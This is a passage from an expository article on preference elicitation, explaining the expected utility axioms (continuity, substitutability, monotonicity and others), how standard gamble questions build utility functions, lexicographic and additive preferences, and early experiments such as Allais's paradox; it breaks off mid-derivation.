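# Preference elicitation assumptions: continuity, substitutability and monotonicity in specifying utility functions

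## What preference elicitation is, and the assumptions it makes

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend or make a choice for them. The aim is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible result of the choice, with higher numbers for results the person likes better. A few answers can settle a decision with many possible results only if the person's preferences obey certain rules, and much of the research on elicitation concerns what happens when they do not.

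A program can often work out the likely results of each option without consulting its user, but what the user cares about is harder to work out. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which treats the questioning as a series of decisions, notes that utility functions can vary widely between users even when the rest of the problem is the same. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, give the example of a medical program. The right procedure depends on the patient's symptoms, but also on whether the patient would accept some pain to stay more aware, or a lot of discomfort to live longer. A program that never asks about such preferences still acts on somebody's values, which may be those of the doctor, the software company or whoever is paying.

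### Why the answer takes the form of numbers

A goal is the simplest thing to ask for, but it gives no guidance when it can't be met. Boutilier illustrates this in *2534 Lecture 2* (2014), a set of course slides, with a robot that fetches drinks. If the goal is coffee and there is none, the robot has no basis for choosing another drink. But if its owner has ranked coffee above orange juice and orange juice above tea, the robot can bring orange juice.

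A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between actions as long as chance plays no part. Suppose, though, that the trip to the coffee room carries a 5% risk of damage to the robot, the trip to the juice machine carries a 1% risk, and the battery has enough charge for only one of them. Coffee is better than juice, and either is better than damage, but the right choice also depends on how much better coffee is than juice, relative to how much better juice is than damage.

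Some vocabulary helps here. An *outcome* is anything the person may end up with and has preferences about. A *preference* is a comparison between two outcomes: A ≻ B means that A is strictly better for this person, A ∼ B that the person is indifferent, and A ⪰ B that A is at least as good. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one; [p : A, 1 − p : B] gives A with probability p and otherwise B. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

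u([p₁ : A₁, …, pₖ : Aₖ]) = p₁u(A₁) + … + pₖu(Aₖ)

Each of the robot's trips is a lottery. Assume that damage has utility 0, coffee has utility 1, and the robot always gets the drink if nothing goes wrong. If juice has utility 0.9, the expected utility is 0.95 for the coffee room and 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, for the juice machine, so the robot should go for coffee. If juice has utility 0.98, the expected utility for the juice machine rises to about 0.97, so the robot should go for juice. The better choice changes even though both utilities for juice fit the same ranking of outcomes.

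Utilities form an *interval scale*, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the relative size of differences is not. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility to temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius still equals the step from 20 to 30 on both scales. Likewise, multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100, or adding 7 to each, does not change the ranking of lotteries.

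Dollar amounts can't simply serve as utilities, because people often don't value a lottery at its average payout. Poole and Mackworth note that most people would rather have a million dollars than toss a coin for two million or nothing, though the average payout is the same. One measure of this caution is the *certainty equivalent*, the sure outcome that a person finds exactly as good as a given lottery. For an even chance of $200,000 or nothing, which pays $100,000 on average, Boutilier's slides put it at about $40,000 for many people.

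### The six axioms

People could answer questions about lotteries in ways that no set of utilities would fit. The axioms of expected utility theory rule this out by placing conditions on preferences. Poole and Mackworth list six axioms and call an agent rational if it obeys all of them. The symbols below follow their lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* (2023). A, B and C are outcomes, which may themselves be lotteries, and p and q are probabilities.

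- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there is a p such that B ∼ [p : A, 1 − p : C].
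- Substitutability: replacing an outcome in a lottery by an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. If A ∼ B, then [p : A, 1 − p : C] ∼ [p : B, 1 − p : C].
- Monotonicity: of two lotteries over the same two outcomes, the one with the larger chance of the better outcome is preferred. If A ≻ B and p > q, then [p : A, 1 − p : B] ≻ [q : A, 1 − q : B].
- Reduction of compound lotteries: only the final probabilities of outcomes matter, not the number of stages in which chance decides. For example, [p : A, 1 − p : [q : B, 1 − q : C]] ∼ [p : A, (1 − p)q : B, (1 − p)(1 − q) : C].

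Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to another, at least implicitly. This defence is weak when a person is being asked for preferences rather than forced to choose. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, call the assumption that people can always make up their minds coherently "mind boggling". The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but strictly prefers C to A. Starting with A, they should be willing to pay a little to exchange it for C, then trade C for B and B for A, and then pay again for C.

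In their book, Poole and Mackworth call reduction "decomposability" and gloss it as "no fun in gambling". A person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption, unless the description of the outcomes includes that enjoyment.

Textbooks differ in how strongly they state some axioms. Boutilier's slides give a weak form of monotonicity, in which a larger chance of the better outcome is never worse. Alone, this would allow a person to be indifferent between a 30% and a 60% chance of a prize. Substitutability also has a stronger form, *independence*, which covers preference as well as indifference. If A is at least as good as B, then a lottery containing A is at least as good as the same lottery with B in its place. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) give versions for indifference, weak preference and strict preference,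 and note that all of them are equivalent under suitable ordering and continuity conditions. Schwarz's version of continuity doesn't require exact indifference, only that some lottery over A and C ranks strictly between A and B, and another strictly between B and C.

The axioms matter because of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If a person's preferences obey the axioms, some utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever lottery the person prefers, and only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Authors now usually state the theorem with four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), as Demski does in a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum. They can omit monotonicity because it follows from the strict form of independence, and they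 can omit reduction if they define a lottery by its final probabilities alone. Schwarz keeps reduction as a separate axiom, for a total of five.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence, but Fishburn and Wakker trace how it entered the theory implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied probabilities to classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries, which assumes that swapping one member of a class for another makes no difference. They compared this to mass, where replacing one object with another of the same mass leaves the combined mass unchanged. Physicists have established this by experiment, but Fishburn and Wakker remark that the corresponding claim about lotteries has no such support. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the independence condition in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

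### Names that mislead

Bruda (2023) calls completeness "orderability" in *CS 316*, and *Expected-Utility Axioms*, a teaching summary from Columbia University, calls it "connectedness". These variants cause little confusion, but other names have a second meaning in economics and can mislead a reader who knows that meaning.

Substitutability here concerns lotteries. In economics, two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with apples and pears, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with left and right shoes. The argument for the axiom is that a lottery delivers only one of its outcomes, so the outcomes cannot act as substitutes or complements for each other. Goods within a single outcome can. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a traveller who values a flight and a hotel booking for the same day at 100 together, and every other combination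 at 20 or less. Those preferences are compatible with all six axioms, but they violate additive independence, a further assumption under which a program may score each feature of an outcome separately and add up the scores.

Monotonicity here concerns probabilities. Economists often use the word to mean "more is better", and Bell and colleagues cite the standard assumption that utility rises with the amount of every resource. Neither condition implies the other. In *Preferences and Utility*, the corresponding section of their second edition, Poole and Mackworth describe Chris, who does not want more than $60 for fear of losing it or having it stolen, so more money is not always better for Chris. Chris can still obey the axiom by preferring, among lotteries between $60 and $100, the one with the larger chance of $60.

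Continuity for bundles of goods means that a small enough change in the quantities never overturns a strict preference. Chris's preferences break this assumption if only the toy counts, because Chris prefers $30 to $29 but loses that preference if the $30 falls short by any amount. The lottery version of continuity can still hold. As long as $29 is worth more to Chris than nothing, there may well be some chance of $30, with nothing otherwise, that Chris finds exactly as good as a sure $29.

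Independence has several names. The Columbia summary calls it the "substitution axiom or sure-thing principle", although the sure-thing principle strictly belongs to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice without given probabilities. Schwarz calls it independence "of irrelevant alternatives". Boutilier's slides reserve that phrase for a different condition, under which adding an option to a menu does not change how the existing options compare.

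### The standard gamble

The question most closely tied to the axioms is the *standard gamble*. The questioner names an outcome and asks whether the person would rather have it for sure or take a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Either answer bounds the utility of the sure outcome. By changing p and asking again, the questioner can narrow down the probability at which the person is indifferent. This precision may be unnecessary in practice, since Boutilier notes that a program can usually find the best decision without knowing the whole utility function.

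Bell and colleagues give an example in which one such question is enough. A hypothetical patient, Ms Jones, has lung cancer and must choose between two treatments. Out of every 100 patients, the numbers with each outcome are as follows:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Survives treatment, dies within the first year | 20 | 21 |
| Survives one year, dies before the end of the fifth | 32 | 53 |
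| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 |

They picture an urn of 100 balls, each labelled with one outcome under treatment A and one under treatment B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls show the same outcome under both treatments, which, they argue, means those balls can't affect the choice. On the other 22, A brings 10 deaths during treatment and 12 survivals of at least five years, while B brings one death within the year and 21 survivals of one to five years. They then make this smaller problem slightly less favourable to A. One of A's long survivals becomes a death during treatment, leaving 11 of each, and B's one death becomes a survival of one to five years, so B now offers that outcome for certain. They ask whether Ms Jones would give up a certain one to five years for an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five years. She would, so she prefers A even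 in the less favourable version and should choose treatment A.

The axioms link that answer to the treatment. By reduction, she can treat the urn as a 22% chance of facing the smaller problem, and by independence, she can ignore the other 78%. By monotonicity, 12 long survivals in 22 are better than 11. Independence also implies that B improves when a longer survival replaces an early death, and transitivity connects these steps. Continuity wasn't needed here because the question only required a yes or no, but it is needed when the questioner wants the exact probability at which she would be indifferent.

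Ms Jones may still object. Bell and colleagues imagine her asking whether, after choosing A and drawing a ball, she would also learn what the B label said. If she would be bothered by what she might have had, then the rearrangement was not harmless, because she cares how the labels are paired.

### Three uses of the axioms

Whether that objection counts against the axioms depends on what they are used for. Bell and colleagues distinguish three uses. In a *descriptive* use, the axioms are part of a theory of how people choose, and are judged by whether people choose that way. In a *normative* use, they set a standard for an ideally rational chooser, and are judged by whether that standard is acceptable on reflection. In a *prescriptive* use, they are meant to help real people, who have limited attention and mixed feelings, choose better, and are judged by whether they do.

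The same behaviour matters in different ways to a descriptive theory, a normative theory and an adviser. One lottery has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. People sometimes choose the dominated lottery. A descriptive theory needs to explain that choice. The choice doesn't change the normative standard, though it would count against a normative theory if the theory recommended the dominated lottery. An adviser would treat the choice as a problem to solve, perhaps by putting the question differently. Poole and Mackworth accept that prospect theory, a descriptive rival to expected utility that measures gains and losses from the person's current position, predicts human choices better, but they still build their artificial agents on expected utility.

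Elicitation is prescriptive, but it depends on the other two uses. It takes the axioms as a standard for turning a few answers into a recommendation, and people's real answers must come close enough to that standard for the recommendation to be their own. Practitioners disagree about whether the questions reveal a utility function or help to create one. Boutilier's 2002 model assumes that each user has a true utility function, which stays fixed throughout the questioning, and that answers sometimes depart from it through *response error*, random variation that may produce different answers to the same question. Bell and colleagues call the idea that utilities already exist deep down a "Platonic myth". They think the adviser and client build the function gradually, starting with a few simple hypothetical comparisons and revising answers that clash. They concede that they have no statistical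 evidence that people who learn this method do better than people who do not. The disagreement affects how an adviser should treat an answer that breaks an axiom. In Boutilier's model, the answer is noise, and more questions will help to cancel it out. For Bell and colleagues, it is a reason to go back to the client, who may change the answer or may, like Ms Jones, have a good reason for it.

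## Theory: how each axiom helps to build a utility function

An adviser can build a utility function by asking a standard gamble question about every outcome between the best and the worst. The axioms justify treating each answer as a single number and combining the numbers to score options the adviser never asked about.

A hypothetical patient has an illness that may end in full recovery, mild disability, severe disability or death, which she ranks in that order. Treatment A gives her a 50% chance of full recovery, a 40% chance of mild disability and a 10% chance of severe disability. Treatment B gives her a 94% chance of full recovery and a 6% chance of death. Her adviser sets the utility of full recovery at 1 and that of death at 0, and still needs utilities for the two disabilities.

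### One number for each outcome

An adviser asks a woman whether she would rather have mild disability for certain or a gamble that brings full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. She takes the gamble at p = 1, when full recovery is certain, and refuses it at p = 0, when death is certain. Her answer must change somewhere in between, and monotonicity ensures that it changes only once.

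Poole and Mackworth prove in *Axioms for Rationality*, a section of the second edition of their textbook, that there is a single probability at which a person switches from preferring mild disability to preferring the gamble. Let p be the gamble's probability of its better outcome, and suppose she finds mild disability at least as good as the gamble at p = 0.9. By monotonicity, the gamble at 0.9 is better than the gamble at 0.8, so by transitivity, mild disability is better than the gamble at 0.8. The same holds for every other probability below 0.9. Likewise, if she finds the gamble at least as good as mild disability at some probability, she prefers the gamble at every higher one. Completeness guarantees that she can compare the two at every p.

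A patient who violated monotonicity might accept the gamble at 90%, refuse it at 95% and accept it again at 99%. The adviser would still get a number, but it would depend on which probabilities they happened to ask about.

Monotonicity doesn't determine what she prefers at the switching probability itself. Continuity guarantees a probability at which she is indifferent, and this must be the switching probability. Without continuity, a patient might refuse any gamble that carries a risk of death, however small. She would switch at p = 1, but she wouldn't be indifferent there, because the gamble then guarantees full recovery, which she prefers to mild disability. An adviser who used her switching probability as the utility of mild disability would set it to 1, the same as for full recovery.

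Assume that our patient does obey continuity, and that her indifference probabilities, 0.95 for mild disability and 0.70 for severe disability, are her utilities. They describe her choices between gambles and need not match how strongly she feels about the outcomes. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, contrasts two ways to find the sum of money whose utility lies halfway between those of $0 and $100. One, which builds on work by Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is to find the amount that a person prefers to $0 as strongly as they prefer $100 to that amount. The other, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is to find the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $0 or $100. The two amounts may differ, and an adviser who wants to rank lotteries needs the second because it comes from questions about lotteries.

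### From outcomes to treatments

Substitutability carries the answers over to the treatments. The patient finds mild disability exactly as good as a 95% chance of full recovery with a 5% chance of death. The adviser can therefore put that gamble in place of mild disability in treatment A without making A better or worse, and can do the same for severe disability with the 70% gamble. Treatment A is now a lottery with two stages, which always ends in full recovery or death. By reduction, only the final probabilities matter, so the adviser can multiply the stages together:

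| Outcome of treatment A | Chance | Chance of full recovery in the equivalent gamble | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mild disability | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Severe disability | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.95 |

(Strictly, the axiom of substitutability covers lotteries with two branches, and A has three. Reduction solves this too. A is equivalent to a 40% chance of mild disability and a 60% chance of a second lottery, which gives full recovery five times in six and severe disability once in six.)

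So treatment A is exactly as good for her as a 95% chance of full recovery with a 5% chance of death. Treatment B is already a gamble between the same two outcomes, with a 94% chance of full recovery. By monotonicity, she prefers the larger chance of the better outcome, so the adviser should recommend A.

The same steps work for any lottery. Suppose each outcome oᵢ is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(oᵢ) and the worst otherwise. Then a lottery that gives each oᵢ with probability pᵢ is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability

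p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

and the worst otherwise. This sum is the expected utility. Nothing in the argument assumes that the patient cares about averages or will face the choice many times. The sum is also not a forecast of what will happen to her. Treatment A can't kill her, even though she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 5% chance of death.

If she breaks substitutability but obeys the other axioms, she still has a switching probability for each treatment as a whole, so there are still numbers that rank all lotteries correctly. But the adviser can't calculate them from the utilities of the outcomes. For instance, she might find A as good as a 98% chance of full recovery because it removes all risk of death, and the adviser could learn this only by asking about A directly. If she breaks reduction instead, she may value the two-stage version of A differently from a one-stage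 gamble with the same final probabilities. In that case, comparing 95% with 94% doesn't show which treatment she prefers.

The best and worst outcomes are convenient reference points, but any two outcomes will work if the patient prefers one to the other. Fishburn's proof uses this fact to cover cases with no best or worst outcome. Suppose the patient later learns of a condition that she considers worse than death, and is indifferent between death and a gamble with a 20% chance of full recovery and an 80% chance of that condition. The gamble must have the same utility as death, which is 0. If u is the utility of the condition, then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8u = 0, so u = −0.25. The adviser can add the new outcome without asking about the old ones again.

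### How many questions, and how precise

The adviser can find a switching probability by starting in the middle and halving the interval with each answer. For mild disability, the questions would use chances of full recovery of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75%, and then about 96.9%, 95.3% and 94.5%. The patient would choose mild disability in the first four, the gamble in the next two, and mild disability in the last. These seven answers would place the utility of mild disability between 0.945 and 0.953, an interval less than 0.01 wide. Seven more answers would narrow the utility of severe disability to an interval of the same width.

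Those 14 answers are enough to score every lottery over the four outcomes and to rank any two that are not nearly tied. Even if probabilities are limited to whole percentages, there are 176,851 such lotteries. Without substitutability, the elicitor would have to ask separate questions about each one.

How much precision the adviser needs depends on the decision. With severe disability at 0.70, treatments A and B tie when mild disability has a utility of 0.925, since 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.925 + 0.07 = 0.94. Below 0.925, the advice changes to B. The utility of severe disability matters less because A is less likely to lead to it than to mild disability. With mild disability at 0.95, the utility of severe disability could fall from 0.70 to 0.60 before the advice changed. An error of 0.01 in both utilities would shift A's score by at most 0.005, half the gap between the treatments.

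Two well-chosen questions would have been enough to choose A over B. If the patient prefers mild disability to the gamble at 94%, and severe disability to the gamble at 65%, then A scores at least 0.50 + 0.376 + 0.065 = 0.941, which is higher than B's score. Algorithms that look for such questions can save much effort, but they rely on the same axioms to turn the answers into a recommendation.

Other decisions need far more precision. Poole and Mackworth describe a risk-averse person for whom $1 million has utility 1, nothing has utility 0 and $999,000 has a utility of about 0.9997. This person should be willing to pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03% chance of losing the whole million. An adviser who knew the utility of $999,000 only to within 0.01 couldn't tell whether the insurance was worth buying. Only twelve halvings would bring the interval below 0.0003, but the last few questions would be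 hard to answer because the person would have to distinguish between chances such as 99.95% and 99.98%.

### Why monotonicity follows from independence

Under strict independence, replacing a possible outcome of a lottery with a better one improves the lottery. Together with reduction, this property implies monotonicity.

Strict independence implies that a 60% chance of full recovery is better than a 30% chance, with death otherwise in both cases. Certain death is the same as a lottery that gives death with probability 0.6 and death with probability 0.4. Replacing death with full recovery in the 0.6 branch is an improvement, so the 60% chance of recovery is better than certain death. The 30% chance can be written as a two-stage lottery, in which a coin toss gives either the 60% chance or certain death. By strict independence, replacing certain death with the 60% chance is another improvement,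 and the coin toss then gives the 60% chance whichever way it lands.

The general proof follows the same steps, and Fishburn gives a slightly different version of it. Let X ≻ Y and p > q, and write L(p) for the lottery [p : X, 1 − p : Y].

1. L(p) ≻ [p : Y, 1 − p : Y] by strict independence, and the right-hand side is just Y. So L(p) ≻ Y.
2. By reduction, L(q) ∼ [q/p : L(p), 1 − q/p : Y], because the chance of X in the second lottery is (q/p) × p = q.
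3. Since L(p) ≻ Y, strict independence gives [q/p : L(p), 1 − q/p : L(p)] ≻ [q/p : L(p), 1 − q/p : Y].
4. The left-hand side is just L(p), so L(p) ≻ L(q).

Monotonicity follows from strict independence and reduction, so anyone who prefers the smaller chance of the better outcome must also be breaking at least one of those two axioms. But someone who treats a 95% chance as if it were smaller, which is one form of probability weighting, may break independence and still always prefer the larger chance. Passing a test of monotonicity is therefore only weak evidence that the expected utility formula will work for someone.

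Fishburn describes other sets of axioms that lead to the same theorem, so it is hard to say how much any one axiom contributes to the result. For independence, Israel Herstein and John Milnor assumed in 1953 only that if X ∼ Y, then an even chance of X or Z is exactly as good as an even chance of Y or Z. They made up for this weaker axiom with a stronger continuity axiom. It requires that if every gamble in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and their probabilities approach a limit, then the gamble at that limit is also at least as good as Y.

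Completeness and transitivity of indifference can also be relaxed. Fishburn reports that a utility function can still give X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the person strictly prefers X to Y, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. An adviser using such a function would never contradict a strict preference, but might recommend one option over another when the person has no view about which is better.

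Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved the standard theorem for finitely many outcomes in Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They showed that preferences have an expected utility function if and only if they obey the axioms. In the 2026 edition, they derive monotonicity before they introduce continuity, which confirms that monotonicity doesn't depend on continuity.

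*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof in Lean, another language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof is valid, but its continuity axiom is too strong. Whenever X ⪰ Y ⪰ Z and X ≻ Z, the axiom requires some mixture of X and Z to be strictly better than Y. Since Y may be X itself, some mixture of X and Z would have to be better than X, but independence makes every such mixture worse. Only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the axioms. Requiring X ≻ Y ≻ Z would remove the conflict. Li's proof of monotonicity uses only independence, so the problem doesn't affect it. The paper also includes a program for eliciting a utility function, but the part that should construct the function is a placeholder that gives every outcome a utility of 0.

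### Utility without continuity

The patient who refuses any risk of death violates continuity but satisfies the other axioms. Suppose she compares treatments first by the chance of survival, and by expected quality of life only if that chance is the same. This lexicographic preference is complete and transitive. It also obeys strict independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences between them in proportion but never reverses them.

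No single number for each outcome can represent her preferences over lotteries, but a pair of numbers can. Let the first measure survival and the second quality of life:

| Outcome | Survival | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Mild disability | 1 | 0.9 |
| Severe disability | 1 | 0.3 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

To compare two treatments, the adviser works out the expected value of each column and looks at quality of life only if the survival figures are equal. Treatment A scores 1 for survival and B scores 0.94, so she prefers A whatever their quality-of-life scores. Melvin Hausner proved more generally in 1954 that, without continuity, the remaining axioms still give an expected utility, but it is a vector, a list of numbers that one compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary.

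The standard gamble would give an adviser only the first column. The patient's switching probability is 1 for both disabilities, so the adviser would record a utility of 1 for every outcome except death. These utilities happen to give the right advice about A and B, but they don't distinguish A from a treatment that always leads to severe disability. Both score 1, although the patient prefers A. The adviser can fix this with a second round of questions about only the outcomes she survives, with full recovery as the best and severe disability as the worst. The adviser has to notice the problem first, but a utility of 1 for severe disability is a strong hint.

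Fishburn calls continuity more "a concession to our system of real numbers" than a requirement of rationality. He still sees some common sense in it: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, it seems reasonable that a small enough chance of Z could be worth accepting to get X instead of Y.

Gérard Debreu proved a similar result for bundles of goods in 1954. If someone's preferences over bundles are complete, transitive and continuous (in the sense that applies to goods), then a continuous utility function represents them. This function only ranks bundles, and the sizes of the differences in utility have no meaning, because the theorem involves no lotteries.

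Even an ordinal utility function may not exist for lexicographic preferences. Suppose someone always prefers more bread, and cares about wine only when the amounts of bread are equal. For each amount of bread x, they prefer x with one glass of wine to x with none. A utility function would have to give the first bundle a higher number than the second, and there is always a fraction between two different numbers. The intervals for different amounts of bread can't overlap, because a bundle with more bread must always get a higher number. Each amount of bread would therefore need its own fraction. But the amount of bread can be any nonnegative real number, and there are more of these than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

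The difficulty disappears if the goods come in whole units up to some limit. For example, if there are at most nine glasses of wine, the function 10 × loaves + glasses ranks every bundle correctly. In principle, this approach doesn't work for lotteries, because probabilities vary continuously even when there are only three outcomes.

### Why no finite set of answers can refute continuity

Barring response error, a single answer can reveal a violation of monotonicity if the person prefers a 30% chance of a prize to a 60% chance of it. Continuity is harder to refute because it asserts only that some probability would make the person indifferent. An adviser would have to rule out every probability, and each question rules out only some of them.

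Suppose the patient chooses mild disability over gambles with a 1% risk of death, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. Her answers fit a lexicographic preference for survival, but they also fit an ordinary utility of 0.99995 for mild disability, which would lead her to accept any risk below 0.005%. If she also refused a 0.001% risk, that would rule out 0.99995, but 0.999995 would still fit.

The same is true of any finite questionnaire, including one that compares complicated treatments. Take a patient with the pairs of numbers in the table above, and define a single utility as

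u = survival + ε × quality of life

where ε is a small positive number. In any finite list of questions, some difference in expected survival is the smallest one above zero. If ε is small enough, no difference in quality of life can outweigh it, so u ranks those treatments by survival first. When two treatments are equal in survival, u ranks them by quality of life. This single utility function therefore reproduces every answer, and it obeys continuity.

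An adviser could ask a person directly whether she would accept any risk of death, however small, to avoid mild disability. If she says no and means it literally, her answer contradicts continuity. But her answer covers infinitely many choices, most of which she has never considered, so it is weaker evidence than an actual choice.

The advice is often the same whichever description is correct. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) points out that the discontinuity in such preferences matters only for marginal differences. For example, Samsung's Galaxy A51 phone costs $479.99 in Canada and has 64 GB of storage, while the Galaxy A71 costs $599.99 and has 128 GB. A buyer who puts price first and storage second chooses the A51, and would still choose it if the A71 became slightly cheaper. The buyer's rule looks unreasonable only when one phone costs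 slightly more than the other and is much better.

Whether preferences satisfy continuity may matter more in medicine, where risks can be very small. A patient who always puts survival first would choose certain severe disability over full recovery with a one-in-a-billion risk of death. But if the patient's earlier answers had led an adviser to give severe disability a utility of 0.9999, the adviser would recommend taking the risk. Only the continuity assumption supports extending the patient's answers to a probability far smaller than any in the questions.

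### Outcomes with many attributes

The construction works well with four outcomes, but many real decisions involve far more. If an outcome has ten attributes with five levels each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible outcomes. At seven questions for each outcome except the best and the worst, the adviser would need about 68 million answers. Answering them at ten seconds each would take more than 21 years without a break.

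The axioms don't reduce the number of questions the adviser has to ask. They govern how a person's preferences over lotteries relate to the utilities of the outcomes, but they allow those utilities to be any numbers. A person who obeys every axiom could have an unrelated utility for each of the 9,765,625 outcomes. To ask fewer questions, the adviser has to assume something about how the attributes combine.

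The simplest assumption is additive independence, which gives an *additive* utility function, a sum of separate scores:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ assigns each level of attribute i a score from 0 to 1, and the weight λᵢ measures how much that attribute matters. For the ten attributes, the adviser needs three intermediate scores per attribute and nine weights (the tenth follows if the weights add up to one). That makes 39 numbers, or 273 questions at seven questions per number.

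An additive utility function exists if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same *marginal* probabilities, which are the probabilities for the levels of each attribute taken separately. The condition is necessary because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected utility of an additive function depends only on the marginals. Fishburn calls this condition value independence, and credits the full proof to his own work in 1965 and to Robert Pollak in 1967.

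A car buyer in Boutilier's *2534 Lecture 2* breaks this condition. The buyer scores combinations of colour and body style as follows:

| | Sedan | Coupe | Hatchback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

One lottery offers an even chance of a blue sedan or a red coupe, and a second offers an even chance of a blue coupe or a red sedan. Both give a 50% chance of blue and a 50% chance of a sedan, so an additive utility function would score them equally. This buyer scores the first at 0.95 and the second at 0.75, so the buyer's utility function is not additive.

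A program that assumed additivity here could give bad advice. Suppose it starts from the blue sedan and changes one attribute at a time. It finds that red lowers the score by 0.2 and a coupe lowers it by 0.3, so it predicts a score of 0.5 for the red coupe. The real score is 0.9. The red coupe is therefore the buyer's second choice, but the program would rank it below both the red sedan and the blue coupe.

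An additive utility function requires more than a ranking on each attribute that stays the same whatever the levels of the others. Suppose someone values a future life at its length in years times a quality score. They prefer more years and better quality, and they rank lotteries over years the same way at every quality above zero. But an even chance of 20 years at quality 1 or 10 years at quality 0.5 has an expected utility of 12.5, while an even chance of 20 years at quality 0.5 or 10 years at quality 1 has an expected utility of 10. Both lotteries give the same chances of each length and each quality, so an additive function would value them equally. Fishburn describes a family of multiplicative functions for preferences like these, which take far fewer questions to elicit than a utility for every outcome.

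The same example shows why an adviser shouldn't test additivity only with sure outcomes. Adding the logarithm of the years to the logarithm of the quality ranks all these lives correctly, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But an adviser who uses this sum to choose between lotteries can recommend the wrong one.

Even when outcomes are certain, additivity needs more than complete, transitive and continuous preferences. Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive score exists if at least three attributes matter and the ranking over any group of attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. With two attributes, the usual theory adds a condition on trade-offs, for example: if (a, y) ∼ (b, x) and (b, z) ∼ (c, y), then (a, z) ∼ (c, x). *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of this theory, and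 its main theorem assumes a condition of this kind instead of deriving it from the others.

A *generalised additive* utility function offers a compromise. It adds up scores for small groups of attributes, and an attribute may belong to more than one group. Boutilier's car buyer has such a function:

u = 0.3 × v₁(colour, body style) + 0.7 × v₂(body style, power)

The table above gives v₁, so the function can represent this buyer's preference for blue sedans and red coupes. A function of this form exists if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. This condition doesn't require the buyer to be indifferent between the two car lotteries, because they give different probabilities of a blue sedan.

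If the ten attributes form a chain of nine overlapping pairs, the adviser needs nine tables of 25 entries each, or 225 numbers at most. That is more than the additive function's 39 but far fewer than 9,765,625. The adviser must also decide which attributes belong together, and the axioms don't help with that. A wrong grouping leads to the same kind of error that the additive program made with the red coupe.

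## Choice experiments on substitutability

Experimenters have tested substitutability since the 1950s, mostly in its stronger form, independence. They give people two choices that differ only in a part the axiom treats as irrelevant, and check whether their preference changes. Many people's preferences change, but the proportion and the direction of the change depend heavily on the experiment's design.

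### Allais's two problems

The French economist Maurice Allais discovered the best-known violation in 1952 and published it in 1953, as Mongin (2018) recounts. It involves two choices, one between options A and B and the other between C and D. With an urn of 100 balls, the prizes in old French francs are as follows:

| Option | 89 balls | 10 balls | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
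| B | 100 million | 500 million | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| D | 0 | 500 million | 0 |

People who violate independence typically choose A over B but D over C. In each choice, 89 of the balls give the same prize under both options, so independence implies they can't affect the preference. On the other 11 balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Economists call this violation the *common-consequence effect*, or the Allais paradox.

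No utility function fits this pair of choices. With prizes in millions, preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

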